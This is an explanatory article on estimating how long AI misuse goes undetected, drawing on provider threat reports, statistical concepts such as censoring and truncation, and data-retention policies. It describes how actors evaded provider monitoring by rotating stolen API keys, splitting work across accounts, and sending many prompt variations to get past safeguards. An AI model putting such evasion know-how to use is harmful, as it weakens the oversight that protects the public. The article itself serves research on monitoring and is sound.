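# Measuring how long AI misuse goes undetected when start dates are unknown and only caught cases are published

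## What detection lag is and how a misuse case comes to be counted

Detection lag is the time between when someone starts misusing an AI service and when the provider, the company that runs the service, identifies the misuse. Providers include OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude. Both forbid uses such as hacking and planning violence, monitor their services for violations, and ban people they catch. They sometimes publish accounts of some of these cases. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers Russian espionage against Ukrainian officials, a network of fake dating apps, and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents.

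People outside the providers want to know how long such misuse usually runs before anyone notices. They have little evidence beyond the published cases, which are a small and unusual share of all cases and often lack a start date. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate a disease's incubation period from patients who can only guess when they were infected, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from epidemiology.

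### The timeline of one operation

The unit to count is the operation, meaning one actor's connected run of misuse, which may span several accounts. Counting accounts would split a long operation into short pieces, because an actor who loses one account can open another. The table shows one made-up operation from sign-up to publication.

| Event | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | 0 | The actor signs up, perhaps for innocent use at first |
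| Onset | 9 | The actor first breaks the provider's rules as part of the operation |
| First automated signal | 23 | A classifier or similar tool flags a conversation |
| Detection | 33 | The provider first identifies the operation as misuse |
| Confirmation | 37 | Investigators establish what the actor did and with which accounts |
| Ban | 39 | The provider closes the accounts |
| Publication | 172 | The provider describes the case in public |

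The middle rows follow the providers' own descriptions of their work. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a ban follows if they find a bannable offense. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes more steps. Its team detects and investigates the activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and shares what it learned "when relevant".

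Real cases do not always follow this order. Anthropic also learns of misuse from intelligence partners and public sources, and OpenAI's content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, mentions reports from users and outsiders, so some operations may have no automated signal before detection. Account creation can also be a poor guide to when misuse began. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The account behind a stolen key belongs to a legitimate customer, who may have opened it years earlier.

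The term "lag" is ambiguous unless the writer names the two events it separates. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines a delay as the time between a primary event and a secondary one. In the made-up operation, the time from onset to first signal is 14 days, from onset to detection 24, from onset to ban 30, and from account creation to ban 39. All four figures are correct, and a journalist could describe any of them as the time it took to catch the attacker. Detection lag is the 24 days from onset to detection.

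Neighbouring fields show how much a measured duration depends on its starting event. *INFERMAL* (2025), an analysis of domain names that criminals register for abuse, measures a domain's "uptime" from the moment its address appears on a blocklist until someone stops the abuse at the level of the domain name system. This excludes any abuse before the listing, so a domain with an uptime of two hours may have been abused for weeks.

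A closer relative of detection lag is "dwell time" in network security, which is roughly how long an intruder stays in a victim's network before anyone finds out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median dwell time of 14 days, and 122 days for espionage, from investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. These figures don't measure detection lag for AI misuse, because dwell time starts at the break-in, and an actor who used a chatbot to pick targets or write malware began misusing the AI service before that. Dwell time also ends when the intruder is found, and the victim may find the intruder while the AI provider still knows nothing.

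Even when both events are defined, the start can be hard to identify. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts to test whether monitoring systems flag harm by an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) at the right moment. They had to distinguish three onsets. Evidence onset is the first point at which the agent commits to anything harmful, goal onset is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's actual goal, and execution onset is the tool call that carries out that goal.

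In their running example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits at message 25 to sending it. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. A monitor that raised the alarm at message 50 would be 25 messages late measured from evidence onset and 17 messages early measured from goal onset. Onset as the table defines it, the first use that breaks the rules, is closest to evidence onset, though a strict policy might place it at the draft in message 14. The choice of onset hardly affects a lag measured in days when the misuse happens within one conversation, but it could account for most of the lag in an operation that opens with vague questions and turns into fraud three months later.

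### Why the length of the lag matters

An actor can keep using the service to do damage until they are banned. Workplace fraud gives a rough idea of how much delay can matter. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* summarises the 2026 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), in which frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000 and those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.12 million. The survey covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, according to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The 28-fold gap can't all be attributed to delay, because the longer frauds are probably run by people with more access and better cover, and might have cost more from the first month.

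With AI misuse, the damage can also come early. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a breach in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall data once it has left. Cutting the detection lag for such an attack from 20 days to 10 would prevent very little of the damage, while cutting it to an hour might prevent nearly all of it. But when a scam takes in new victims every day, each day of delay does about as much harm as the last.

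When measuring harm, the end point is the ban, which can come days after detection. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack roughly thirty organizations and that Anthropic assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days, and published the report on November 13.

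Those dates cover detection, ban and publication. The announcement has no onset date, so a reader cannot calculate the detection lag from it. The detection date may belong in the table's row for the first signal, because Anthropic noticed only "suspicious activity" in mid-September and investigators later recognised it as an espionage campaign.

### From all operations to the published few

In public health, the standard picture of how cases go uncounted is a pyramid. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) draws it with every infection in the community at the base and the cases known to the national health agency at the tip. The paper uses "under-ascertainment" for infected people who never see a doctor, and "underreporting" for those who do see one but whose cases are left out of the statistics because of a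 wrong diagnosis or a missing notification. In its illustration, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care end up in the official count. On those figures, 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,400 infections.

AI misuse has a similar pyramid, with detection in place of the visit to the doctor and publication in place of the report to the agency. The analogy is imperfect because a sick person usually wants a diagnosis, while a fraudster wants to avoid detection. The next table adds a final step, from a published case to one with usable dates, which is particularly important for measuring lags.

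| Stage | What it contains | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
| All operations | Every operation that has begun | None |
| Caught cases | Operations the provider has detected so far | Cases not yet detected (still running unseen); misuse never caught (stopped or moved elsewhere first) |
| Published cases | Caught cases the provider describes in public | Selective publication |
| Published cases with a lag | Cases with a date for both onset and detection | Unknown starts |

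Published cases are deliberately selected. Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

Missing cases bias the average lag when a case's chance of being missing depends on its lag, or on something correlated with it, such as the actor's skill. If a provider instead published a random tenth of its caught cases, their average lag would be a noisier but unbiased estimate of the average for all caught cases. Cases not yet detected always create this dependence, because the longer a case takes to detect, the more likely it is to be still missing. Whether selective publication also creates it depends on which cases the provider considers worth publishing.

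Some cases are known but have no known start date. Dropping them shrinks the sample further and may bias it. If an analyst guesses the date instead, any error in the guess carries over into the lag.

### Hazard, censoring and truncation

Three statistical terms make these problems easier to handle. Hazard is the rate at which an event happens among those to whom it has not yet happened. Suppose that each day 1 in 100 of the working light bulbs in a large building burns out. The hazard is 0.01 a day. Fewer bulbs fail in the tenth month than in the first because fewer are still working, even though the hazard is the same.

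As Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain, a constant hazard corresponds to an exponential distribution of times. If the hazard is *h*, the share of bulbs still working after *t* days is

S(t) = e^(−ht),

and the average life of a bulb is 1/*h*, in this case 100 days. Plenty of real hazards are not constant. Clark and colleagues give leukaemia patients as an example of a rising hazard and patients recovering from surgery as an example of a falling one. A provider's detection hazard could well jump on the day it installs a better classifier.

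Censoring means knowing that an event falls within some range of time without knowing exactly when. If a parcel arrives while a household is away for the weekend, they know only that it came between Friday evening and Sunday night. This is interval censoring. Onset dates are usually interval-censored, and investigators may only be able to place them between the creation of the account and the detection. Right censoring means knowing only that a duration exceeds some value. If a parcel ordered five days ago still hasn't come, its delivery time is known only to be more than five days.

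Right truncation is worse, because the case itself is missing. Suppose a shopper judges a store's delivery times from customer reviews, and customers write a review only after their parcel arrives. For orders placed on Monday, the reviews posted by Friday can cover only those that arrived within four days. Slower orders are missing from the reviews rather than recorded as late, and the shopper has no way to count them.

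Charniga and colleagues warn against confusing truncation with right censoring, where the analyst has a record of the case but no end date. They also note that discarding these open-ended records turns censoring into truncation. Data on AI misuse are truncated from the start because a provider has no case record for an operation it has not noticed. Even with access to every log, the provider's own investigators therefore have truncated data unless they search the logs for what they missed.

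### The worked example

This example uses a fictional population of operations to show how each error changes the numbers. The figures are invented round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and don't indicate how common real misuse is or how long it lasts.

In this worked example, actors begin 1,000 operations a year at a steady pace. Of these, 800 are conspicuous, such as a scammer sending the same crude requests from one account all day. The other 200 are quiet, for example a careful group spreading its work thinly over many accounts. Each operation ends either when the provider detects it or in an unnoticed ending, where the actor stops or moves elsewhere before detection.

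| Kind of operation | New operations a year | Detection hazard (per day) | Unnoticed-ending hazard (per day) | Total hazard (per day) | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 800 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 days |
| Quiet | 200 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 100 days |

Either event ends the operation, so the two hazards add. Each day, the provider detects about 9 in 100 of the conspicuous operations still running, and about 1 in 100 stops unnoticed, so roughly 10 in 100 end. The mean duration is one divided by the total hazard, which gives 1/0.10 = 10 days for conspicuous operations and 1/0.010 = 100 days for quiet ones.

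For simplicity, the example assumes that the hazards never change, that actors do not learn from each other's bans, and that the provider bans actors as soon as it detects them. The last assumption means that duration equals detection lag for any operation the provider catches.

### Three different questions

"How long misuse goes undetected" can mean any of three quantities. To distinguish them, we use *T* for the number of days from an operation's start to its end, and *J* for how it ended, with *J* = 1 if it was detected and *J* = 2 if it ended unnoticed.

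The lag of caught cases is the distribution of *T* among operations with *J* = 1, the ones the provider caught. An average over published cases is at best an estimate of the mean of this distribution.

The duration of all operations is the distribution of *T* regardless of the value of *J*. This is the distribution to use for estimating how much harm misuse does, since a victim loses the same money whether the scammer is later banned or retires.

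The third quantity is the time the provider would need to catch an operation that never stopped. It comes closest to measuring how good the monitoring is, because it leaves out the actor's decision to quit. It is also the strangest of the three, because it assumes that no operation ends unnoticed.

Medical statisticians have worked on this kind of question for decades. In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) call an event a competing event if it makes the event of interest impossible. In their example, a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease can no longer die of the cancer. They distinguish the risk of the event when competing events can occur ("without elimination") from the risk if competing events were eliminated ("under elimination").

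For misuse, the risk without elimination is Pr(*T* ≤ *t*, *J* = 1), the share of all operations that the provider catches within *t* days of onset. This share stays below 100% for any *t* if some actors quit before they are caught. The risk under elimination is the share the provider would catch within *t* days if nobody ever quit. If actors start to quit sooner, the gap between the two can widen, because the provider catches a smaller share with the same tools and staff.

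The worked example simplifies the hypothetical world by assuming that the detection hazard would stay the same if no misuse ended unnoticed. Clark and colleagues state the equivalent condition for medical studies, which is that patients who drop out must be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. That condition fails if, for example, people leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. The assumption could easily fail for misuse too. Some actors presumably quit because a refused request or a suspended account made them nervous, in which case those who quit are disproportionately those the provider was about to catch.

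## What AI providers' published cases say about dates

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish accounts of people who misused their models. None of the fifteen cases in the table below has both a start date and a detection date.

Nine of the cases in the table come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Another is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Four come from OpenAI reports: one from *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), two from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and one from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The last is from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The table leaves out the tracker's later editions, which run through November 2026.

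"First known use" means the earliest misuse of the AI service for which the provider gives a date, excluding the activity that exposed the operation. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the actors.

| Case (service misused) | First known use | Detection | Ban | Publication | How the provider found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations (Claude) | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | November 13, 2025 | Noticed suspicious activity |
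| Stolen key, GTG-50014 (Claude) | Not given; about three weeks of use | Not given | Not given | September 2026 | Not given |
| Hacktivist, GTG-50029 (Claude) | Spring 2026; a month of use | Not given | Not given | September 2026 | Not given |
| Fake news sites, GTG-54002 (Claude) | Not given; websites date from mid-2025 | September 11, 2025 (doubtful) | Not given | September 2026 | Own investigations in the region |
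| Central African radio, GTG-04001 (Claude) | Not given | Not given | Not given | September 2026 | Outside tip |
| Drone swarm, GTG-27005 (Claude) | Mid-May 2026 | Not given | Not given | September 2026 | Own investigations of weapons work |
| Surveillance platform, GTG-54009 (Claude) | Not given | Not given | June 2026 | September 2026 | Not given |
| Dating apps, GTG-15001 (Claude) | April 2026 | Not given | Not given | September 2026 | Not given |
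| Chikungunya virus research (Claude) | Not given | May 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 | Classifier blocked a request |
| Bird flu research (Claude) | Not given; several weeks of use | May 2026 | Not given | September 2026 | Not given |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister (ChatGPT) | Mid-October 2025 | Not given | Not given | February 2026 | Not given |
| "Trolling Stone", comments on an arrest in Argentina (ChatGPT) | October 26, 2025 | Not given | Not given | February 2026 | Not given |
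| "Data Center Bandwagon", posts against US data centers (ChatGPT) | Not given | Not given | Not given | June 2026 | Not given |
| "Nine-emdash Line", posts on the South China Sea (ChatGPT) | Not given | Not given | Not given; apparently before August 25, 2025 | October 2025 | Not given |
| PROMPTFLUX malware (Gemini) | Not given | Early June 2025 | Not given | November 5, 2025 | Not given |

Five of the fifteen cases have a date for first use, and five different cases have one for detection. Three of the fifteen have a date for the ban. Most of these thirteen dates are vague, and only two include the day. In ten cases, the provider doesn't explain how it found the operation.

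These counts overstate how often the reports give dates, because the selection favours cases that have them. Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, names the group's malware, counts more than 20 targeted organizations and describes the theft of over 300,000 identity records, but gives no dates for the group's use of Claude. OpenAI's October 2025 and June 2026 reports give no date of first use, detection or ban for any of their cases. The June 2026 report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, and the only dates for their activity concern related accounts on X from late 2025.

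The publication date is the only column without blanks, but it can't stand in for the detection date because the gap between the two varies too much. It was about two months for the espionage campaign, about four for the two biology cases, and five for PROMPTFLUX, which uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. For the fake news sites it was a full year, if Anthropic did detect them on September 11, 2025.

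### Dates that belong to something else

That September date is doubtful. The operator was a French advertising agency, LKM Company, which used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news outlets. According to Anthropic, the agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the fake X accounts that promoted the articles date from June and July. These dates show when the agency built its network, but it may have started using Claude earlier, to plan the sites, or later, when it needed articles for them.

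Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. September 11 could be the day investigators noticed the articles, or only the day the articles appeared, with investigators finding them months later. The later discovery fits the rest of the report better, because the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025 or later. If Anthropic had detected this one on September 11, it would have waited at least 81 days to ban the account.

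Anthropic also says it disrupted this operation early, by which it means before the sites had attracted real readers. The sites had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

OpenAI's February report is similarly ambiguous about dates. It describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI writes that "in November, we identified accounts" posting a hashtag against Takaichi. November could be when the accounts posted or when OpenAI found them.

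The same case also shows that an actor's campaign can be much older than its misuse of the AI service. The user's prompts described earlier harassment of Chinese dissidents, and OpenAI matched one description to a fake obituary that spread in August 2023. The earliest ChatGPT use that OpenAI dates is from mid-October 2025. Treating August 2023 as the start of the misuse would overstate the lag by more than two years. The error would be larger in the Central African case, because the radio station at its centre dates from 2017, before Claude existed.

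A team of Russian freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but didn't begin work on a swarm of attack drones until mid-May 2026. The team used eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to it only for ordinary freelance work. A detection lag counted from account creation would therefore include months of legitimate use.

Other periods in the reports are the time over which investigators counted activity, which may be shorter than the misuse itself. In the dating-app case, a Chinese studio used Claude to play invented women and men in conversations with real users. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them and about 2.36 million messages during two weeks in April 2026. The studio ran over 20 apps, so it had probably been operating for longer than those two weeks.

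Anthropic's figures on illicit distillation, where a company secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers, work the same way. They cover 14 days for DeepSeek, 17 for Zhipu and 20 for Xiaomi. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. A year-old effort would show at most 30 days of activity in that search.

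The amount of content produced doesn't show how long the misuse lasted. One man in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) used a program that produced fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 prompts. Each count works out to 100 batches, but Anthropic doesn't give the rate, so the misuse could have lasted more than three months at one batch a day or ten days at ten a day.

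### How long an operation ran and how long it went undetected

Even an operation's actual duration may differ from its detection lag, because the two are equal only if the provider catches the operation while it is running and stops it immediately.

The stolen key is the clearest example. Criminals affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, used the key for roughly three weeks. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Anthropic doesn't say why the use ended. It may have disabled the key, the customer may have cancelled it after seeing the bill, or the attackers may have switched to another stolen key.

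If Anthropic had spotted the misuse on day 5 and watched until day 21 before acting, the lag would be 5 days. If the attackers had stopped using the key on day 21 and investigators had found the traffic in old logs on day 90, the lag would be 90 days. In both cases, "roughly three weeks" would correctly describe how long the attackers used the key.

The three weeks also cover only part of the operation. According to Anthropic, ShinyHunters affiliates who obtained a victim's AI keys "switched their own attack workloads" onto them. The affiliates had therefore been running attacks with AI before they had the keys, presumably for some time. If they used Claude for those attacks, the misuse also began earlier.

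For the hacktivist, the stated duration of a month does cover the whole campaign. One French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in the spring of 2026 and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, using only stolen keys. The attacker wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and rotated among them, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. A provider looking at one customer at a time might have seen only scattered bursts of odd activity. The detection lag was at most a month if Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running, and longer if it pieced the campaign together afterwards.

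The bird flu case comes closer to a measured lag. A researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its service exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic discovered this in May 2026. If the researcher was still active then, the lag was probably several weeks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were.

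None of these three figures (three weeks, a month, several weeks) is known to be the time a provider took to notice misuse, so they don't show that providers take about a month to notice it.

Misuse can also continue after detection, which makes the duration longer than the lag. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the accounts that same month, but the operator returned within days. If this counts as the same operation, the detection date remains May 2026 while the duration keeps growing.

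When an actor returns after being caught, it can be unclear whether there is a new detection lag to measure. OpenAI's October 2025 report covers "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had already disrupted and described a year earlier. If this was one continuous operation, OpenAI had detected it by October 2024. If the return was a new operation, its lag runs from when that operation began, and OpenAI doesn't give that date.

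A reader could also confuse a model's refusal with detection. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal prevented some of the harm, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it alerted anyone at the company, and the user still had access two weeks later. In the chikungunya case, however, an automated block led to an investigation. Counting every refusal as a detection gives a lag of zero in both cases.

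### Cases that outsiders found first

Providers learned of some operations from outsiders. Anthropic learned of the Central African operation through a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, who investigate Russian influence. A Russian speaker in Bangui was using Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station, along with forged government documents and contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, which may be why Anthropic hadn't found the account through its own systems.

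Two similar cases are not in the table. A tip from OpenAI about an actor who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to an account that mass-produced political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004). OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", a likely Russian operation that placed articles in African news outlets, after a lead from Meta.

None of these accounts gives the date of the tip. With that date, a reader would know roughly when detection happened, but the resulting lag would still be a poor measure of the provider's monitoring because it would include the time outsiders took to notice the operation and decide to share what they knew. Without the tip, the lag would have been longer, and the provider might never have caught the operation.

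Google's dates need particular care because its threat researchers also look beyond Google's own AI service. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, so a detection date could be the day someone found malware on a victim's computer.

Some of Google's published cases involve misuse of another company's service. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. It got its commands from a Chinese model, Qwen, through the API of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's discovery doesn't show when Hugging Face noticed the misuse, so it doesn't count as a detection when measuring detection lag. Another piece of malware, PROMPTFLUX, calls Google's own model, Gemini. Google identified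 it in early June 2025 and later disabled the associated assets, but doesn't say when it disabled them or how long the malware had been sending requests.

### What lag the dates allow

Incomplete dates can still set limits on the lag between onset and detection. The shortest possible lag runs from the latest possible onset to the earliest possible detection, and the longest runs from the earliest possible onset to the latest possible detection. The date of the first known use shows only that the onset was no later than that day, not how much earlier it was, so most cases have no maximum lag.

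| Case | Detection lag | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | 0 to about 108 days | The project's start in mid-May 2026 was the onset |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | 0 to about 44 days | The request in mid-October 2025 was the onset |
| Fake news sites | 42 to 102 days | Misuse of Claude began in June or July 2025, and Anthropic detected it on September 11 |
| Bird flu research | Several weeks | The researcher was still active when Anthropic found the account |
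| Hacktivist | Up to about a month | Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running |
| Stolen key | Up to about three weeks, for this key only | Anthropic caught the attackers while they were using it |
| The other nine cases | Cannot be computed | |

The drone case has the firmest limits because Anthropic says when the actors started the operation, not just when it first saw them. Anthropic had disrupted every operation in the report by the end of August 2026, so the lag was at most 108 days, from May 15 to August 31. But it could have been as short as one day, and a range that wide is of little use for judging how well the monitoring works.

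The upper limit on how long the campaign against Takaichi went undetected comes from a caption, in which OpenAI notes that as of November 28, 2025, no video on a YouTube channel connected with the campaign had more than four views. OpenAI's investigators must therefore have known about the operation by then, 44 days after October 15. The start date is less certain, because the user also had ChatGPT edit periodic reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI doesn't say when that began. If it began before October, and the reports belong to the same operation, the 44-day maximum no longer holds.

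"Trolling Stone" gives an exact date for one use of ChatGPT, but that date alone doesn't establish how long the misuse went undetected. Someone in this network, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, used ChatGPT to edit an article on October 26, 2025, the day before it appeared online. OpenAI could date this use exactly by comparing the edited text with the published article. The network may have started using ChatGPT weeks earlier, and OpenAI may have noticed the network at any time before the February report.

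A case outside the table may give a minimum time from misuse to ban. Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles and who also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. The report's disruptions begin in December, so if Claude helped with those claims, at least 64 days passed between the misuse and the ban. Anthropic may have identified the account before banning it, so the detection lag could have been shorter.

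Two cases in the table allow an estimate of how quickly the provider acted after detection. In the espionage campaign, the bans took ten days. In the chikungunya case, the block, the investigation and the bans all happened in May 2026, so the process took less than a month. These response times can't be used to estimate how long the misuse went undetected.

Providers may not know some of the missing dates either. When an attacker uses a stolen key, their requests are mixed with those of the legitimate customer, and it may be impossible to identify the first malicious one. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which concealed the content of the requests from Anthropic. A provider can't search old conversations for the start of misuse if it never kept them.

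This can't explain all the blanks, because the reports contain finer timings for other events. Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters affiliate spent about 34 hours copying login tokens from a software company, and that a user drafted a grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Investigators who can time a single session can presumably also find the earliest misuse in the same logs. Publishing that date for each case would show the latest the misuse could have started.

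## When the start of the misuse is unknown

An operation's actual start is harder to establish than its earliest known misuse, even with access to every log the provider still has.

### Why the logs may not settle the date

A log records what a person asked for, but whether a request breaks the rules can depend on what they do with the answer. OpenAI found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests in the hacking cases covered by its October 2025 report. The actors mostly made innocuous requests and probably used the answers harmfully elsewhere.

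Suppose an actor asks for a translation of a parcel notice on Monday, a script for bulk email on Wednesday, and a copy of a bank's login page on Friday. Only Friday's request is an obvious violation. If the parcel notice became the text of a phishing email, the misuse began four days earlier, but an investigator would have to see that email to know.

Some misuse becomes visible only when someone looks at many requests together, as OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an OpenAI employee's example, in which each request looks like ordinary research but the set suggests a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The misuse arguably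 starts with the first variation, though on its own it may look like any other odd prompt.

Investigators date the start of misuse in hindsight and may disagree about which request counts as the first, so a provider that publishes a start date should explain how it chose that date.

The account under investigation may not be the operation's first. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sophisticated misuse that involves many tasks across several sessions and accounts. If an actor misuses one account for 50 days, switches to another and gets caught 12 days later, the detection lag is 62 days, but investigators who haven't linked the accounts will report a lag of 12 days. When the actor uses a stolen key, investigators can instead overestimate the lag by mistaking a legitimate customer's odd request for the attacker's first.

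### How long providers keep their records

Providers usually delete the earliest requests first. OpenAI's retention periods in the table come from the documentation for its API (the interface other software uses to access its models) and its help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's come from *How long do you store my organization's data?* for business customers, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, and *API and data retention* for zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not normally store prompts or responses.

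| Service | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or preventing harm requires it |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | No prompts or responses, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Everything until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days more |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | A copy for up to 30 days |
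| Claude API, standard terms | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days |
| Claude API, zero retention | No prompts or responses, unless automated systems flag them or the law requires it |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers |
| Claude, consumer chats | Deleted chats for up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
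| Claude, flagged content | Prompts and responses for up to two years, classifier scores for up to seven |

The long retention periods for flagged content are of limited help in dating the start of misuse, because a classifier flags requests that look harmful and an operation's earliest requests often don't. Six months later, investigators may still have the flagged requests but not the ones that came before them. In the made-up operation from the first section, the earliest surviving record would be the automated signal on day 23 instead of the onset on day 9, so the lag would appear to be 10 days instead of 24.

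Zero-retention contracts leave even less evidence of when misuse began. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under such contracts, but these could date a violation only if a classifier flagged it. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, but it can't recover the requests that first made it suspicious.

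Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule and describes the temporary exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI are both introducing systems that let business customers hold the logs themselves while automated monitoring looks for patterns. OpenAI would receive only a limited signal about the kind of activity involved, unless the customer chose to share more. It might therefore know that misuse had occurred but need the customer's help to find out when it began.

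Users can also destroy evidence themselves by deleting conversations. OpenAI removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it.

### What deletion does to a measured lag

Network intrusions can begin before the earliest surviving logs. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, malware that gives intruders continuing access to a network. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attribute it to suspected Chinese hackers, who stayed undetected for 393 days on average. Organizations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). If an intrusion lasted 393 days, those logs would miss the first 303 days, or 77% of it. Victims often can't tell how the intruders got in.

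The intruders also deliberately made their intrusions harder to date. Yoder and colleagues found scripts designed to obscure how they had entered, and one copy of BRICKSTORM set to send no network traffic until a date months in the future. An investigator who dated the installation from that traffic would place it months too late. In several cases the intruders had removed the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups. The 393-day average presumably relies on whatever evidence survived, so the true average may well be longer.

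If the oldest surviving log already shows misuse, it gives only a minimum lag. In the worked example, suppose the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, every operation breaks the rules daily, and investigators take the oldest violation they find as the onset. Any lag over 30 days then becomes 30 days, and the average measured lag is

(1 − e^(−30h)) / h,

where *h* is the total hazard. For conspicuous operations that the provider catches, the average barely changes, from 10 days to 9.5, because only 5% of them last longer than 30 days. For quiet operations it falls from 100 days to 26. Quiet operations really last ten times as long as conspicuous ones, but in these data they seem to last less than three times as long.

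The solution is to record such a lag as "at least 30 days". If many lags in a dataset exactly equal the retention period, the analyst has probably recorded minimums as exact values.

### Turning dates into limits

As with the published cases, most lags can only be recorded accurately as intervals. The shortest possible lag is the time from the first confirmed violation to detection. The longest is measured from a date before which the misuse cannot have begun. Each obvious candidate for that date can be too late, so that the true lag may exceed the upper limit, or so early that the limit is too loose to be useful.

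| Candidate for the earliest possible onset | Too late if | Far too early if |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | The actor used other accounts first | The account had a long innocent history, or belongs to the victim of a stolen key |
| Domain registration | The actor used AI to plan the site before registering it | The actor bought an old domain, or ran the site for years without AI |
| Product launch | The actor had test access, or began on an earlier model | The product is years old |

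The launch date of a whole service is usually the safest limit on how early misuse could have started, and the least informative. ChatGPT opened to the public on November 30, 2022, so an operation detected there four years later could have lasted at most four years. If no date can limit when the misuse started, the lag has no upper limit.

The next table shows five invented cases, separate from the worked example.

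| Case | Lag in days | Where the limits come from |
|---|---|---|
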